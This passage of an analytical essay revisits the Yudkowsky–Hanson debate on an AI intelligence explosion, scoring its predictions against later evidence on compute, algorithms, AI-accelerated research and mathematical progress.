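In *Underconstrained Abstractions*, Yudkowsky added that history can support more than one abstraction at once. Every economy on record has run on human brains of much the same design and speed, so two theories of growth can fit that record equally well and still disagree about an economy run by faster minds. This is a form of the reference class problem, and it affects Hanson's theories as much as Yudkowsky's. Economists have tested the theories Hanson used across many countries and centuries, but only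 in economies run by human minds.

### Curves that history could rule out

Yudkowsky's 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, partly met Hanson's demand. It proposed that each side express its assumptions as curves showing how much additional ability a system gains when it uses its existing ability to improve itself. Each side could then state which curves it thought were inconsistent with history.

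A simple equation shows how strongly growth depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose a system's ability *C* starts at 1 and grows at a rate of *C*^*k* a year. If *k* is 0, greater ability doesn't speed up further improvement, and as *k* rises, it does so more.

| *k* | Ability after 0.5 years | After 0.9 years | After 0.99 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1/2 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
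| 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 10 | 100 |

When *k* is 2, the formula gives infinite ability after exactly one year, so something else would have to limit growth before then. Halfway through the year, a forecaster with slightly noisy measurements could hardly tell the first three curves apart, and the fourth would look only moderately better. The last three rows all describe a system that is improving itself, but their forecasts for the end of the year are very different.

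Yudkowsky looked to human evolution for evidence about the real curve. He had argued in 2008 that natural selection acted on our ancestors with roughly constant strength, and that later improvements to the brain don't seem to have taken exponentially longer than earlier ones. That counts against curves on which each step is many times harder than the last. But this is evidence about how hard it is for natural selection to improve brains, and programmers may face quite different obstacles.

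### Scoring the debate

A decade after that report, 1a3orn searched the book for predictions that later events had tested (*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, 2023). For each one, 1a3orn asked who would have been more surprised, someone who had believed Hanson or someone who had believed Yudkowsky.

| Yudkowsky's prediction | Hanson's view | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, is a dead end for AI | Cyc is promising | Yudkowsky |
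| AI will come before computer copies of human brains | The copies are slightly more likely to come first | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| AI systems will struggle to share what they have learned | Designs will become alike, so sharing will get easier | Hanson |
| An improvement to one AI project won't help others much | Improvements will spread | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Computing power and stored knowledge matter more | Hanson |
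| A good enough design can do without most human knowledge | Human knowledge matters a great deal | Unclear |

Overall, 1a3orn thought Hanson had done slightly better, and could see a case for anything from a draw to a clear win for Hanson. 1a3orn concluded, as Hanson had, that people shouldn't rely heavily on abstractions that haven't yet produced good predictions.

That lesson applies to optimization only if Yudkowsky based his predictions on optimization, and most of them had another basis. He rejected Cyc because it would fail McDermott's renaming test. If arbitrary symbols replaced its English words, Cyc would contain almost no knowledge, while Deep Blue would play chess just as well. Hanson trusted Cyc's creator, Douglas Lenat, who had concluded from an earlier program that AI systems learn slowly because they have so little knowledge.

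The concept of optimization power also doesn't help predict whether AI or copied brains will come first. Hanson had projected that the copies would take two to six decades, which meant 2028 at the earliest, so that projection hasn't failed yet. His mistake was accepting older AI researchers' opinion that their field was many decades from success.

On sharing, Yudkowsky was the one who extrapolated. He had seen many incompatible designs at AI conferences and expected them to stay incompatible. Hanson relied on a pattern from other technologies, which tend to start with many designs and then settle on one. AI developers did settle on neural networks, and largely on one type, the transformer. People now adapt a network trained for one purpose to another, and an improvement to transformers can help with text, speech and images.

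Several of 1a3orn's readers disputed this verdict. One argued that developers mostly train each new model from scratch, which would be very surprising on Hanson's view. Others said that averaging two networks works only if they started out the same and shared their early training. A reader on the other side replied that hobbyists were already passing on abilities by training small models on text written by GPT-4. The objections are reasonable when applied to what models have learned, but they hardly apply to the spread of better methods, which Hanson was right about.

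The evidence on human knowledge was mixed in 2023. AlphaGo Zero had learned to play Go at a superhuman level in 2017 without studying human games, and Yudkowsky counted this in his favour. Language models, which are much more general, learn from a large share of everything people have written. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the published training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year. Better data had reduced the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 12.0, and better models and training methods had reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These results favour Hanson, though the experiments were small and covered only the first stage of training.

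The claim most closely tied to optimization was about breadth. Yudkowsky had defined intelligence as efficient optimization across domains, and he wrote in the debate that a machine able to do biology research would also be able to learn many other jobs. He later said that GPT-3, with its simple design and wide abilities, had proved him more right than he expected. 1a3orn searched the book for a clear prediction that simple designs would generalize and didn't find one. Some readers thought 1a3orn had been too kind to Hanson, though, whose admiration for Cyc suggests that he expected each skill to need its own engineering. The breadth of today's models fits Yudkowsky's concept better, but defining intelligence as broad doesn't imply that broad systems will be simple to build.

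Another reader compared both men to astrologers, who are good at writing things that people later take for correct predictions. The reader suggested that a prediction may not have been a forecast if people still argue, after its time has passed, about whether it came true.

### Computing power and algorithms since 2023

1a3orn gave extra weight to Yudkowsky's mistake about computing power. Yudkowsky had roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. From 2012 to 2020, developers doubled the computing power behind their largest training runs about every six months, and those increases produced much of the progress. Yudkowsky's concept of optimization power distinguishes the resources a process uses from how efficiently it uses them, but it doesn't show which will be scarce. He thought algorithms would matter more partly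 because a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so he attributed most of the difference in ability to better algorithms.

The evidence has since shifted in his favour. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in AI capabilities. Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. But he still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* goes further, describing the story of AI progress as "dominated by scale".

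One reason for the disagreement is that many algorithms are valuable only at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments comparing the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. With about 10¹⁵ operations, the LSTM needed about six times as much computing power to match the transformer's performance. With 10¹⁷, it needed 28 times as much, and at the scale researchers used when they introduced the transformer in 2017, it needed an estimated 91 times as much. Someone testing both designs on a small machine would have seen only a fraction of the benefit, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the gain came from the algorithm alone.

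This isn't true of every improvement. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, sped up the small networks of 2016, and Epoch AI notes that developers still often use it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations behind two well-known language models and estimated that about half would have been possible with no more computing power than was used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. For innovations that needed a lot of computing power, the requirement doubled every year.

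Yudkowsky was therefore more right about the importance of algorithms than he seemed in 2023, but he still looks wrong about how little hardware AI would need. At 50 billion operations a second, a good desktop from 2008 would take about 60 million years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky was talking about running a mind, which takes far less computing power than training one. 1a3orn replied that the models small enough to run on a home computer were much less capable and couldn't keep learning as a person does.

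The same question now affects forecasts of how fast AI can improve itself. METR estimated that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year, and that AI was responsible for 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is under half once the company's extra computing power for experiments is counted. In the model he uses, progress is proportional to

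(research labour)^0.55 · (computing power for research)^0.45

If AI quadruples research labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes only 2.1 times as fast. To make it four times as fast, the company must also quadruple its computing power, which means obtaining more chips. This relationship between inputs and progress is much the kind of curve that Yudkowsky asked for in 2013, and people can use data to dispute its exponents.

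Algorithms that depend on scale are a further obstacle to an explosion driven by software alone, because researchers with a fixed supply of chips can't keep scaling up. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects the effect to be small because of how he thinks AI companies measure their progress. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is sceptical that AI will take off by improving itself. No system has yet pulled far ahead of all the others within weeks, so the main prediction of the 2008 debate is still open.

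### How trends have done

Simple extrapolation recently failed in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record was four in a year. A forecaster who treated that record as the normal rate, and assumed that problems are solved independently, would have expected two in six months. The logarithmic score penalizes that forecast by about 89 bits.

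The old rate reflected the work of human mathematicians, and AI systems had begun to do that work. *The Weak Inside View* had warned against extending a trend past a change in whatever produces it, so Yudkowsky's advice on method was good here. A forecaster who followed it would have distrusted the old rate, but would not have had grounds from it to expect 32 solutions in 2026.

AI's own record was a poor guide too. Several models solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which few mathematicians had expected so soon, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The result didn't show that AI could do research, because Olympiad problems have known answers. In October 2026 OpenAI published solutions or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model, or 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026)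 point out in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45% on another set of problems. At that rate, the model would have made progress on about 1,800. The human record had led to a forecast that was far too low. The forecast from the AI record was nearly five times too high, presumably because the second set of problems was harder.

Trends in benchmark scores have done better over short periods. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) tested six forecasting methods on past results, then used one to predict scores at the start of 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. It predicted 87% for the best systems and 54% for models with only simple supporting software. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored about 81% at its best and about 74% with simple software, so the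 first forecast was slightly too high and the second much too low.

The time horizons that METR estimates for AI models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Extending that trend gives a little over two hours for November 2025. METR estimated nearly five hours for Opus 4.5, but with a plausible range from under two hours to over twenty. Even this record is becoming less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

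Forecasts based on optimization rarely come with a date and a probability, so there is little to compare with these trends. The closest thing to a direct contest is a pair of forecasts that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published in 2022. Christiano, who expected smoother AI progress than Yudkowsky did, gave about an 8% chance that an AI system would be able to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which puts Yudkowsky at least one bit ahead. But he hadn't calculated his 16% from any measure of optimization, and had said he would want to see the available metrics before giving a higher figure.
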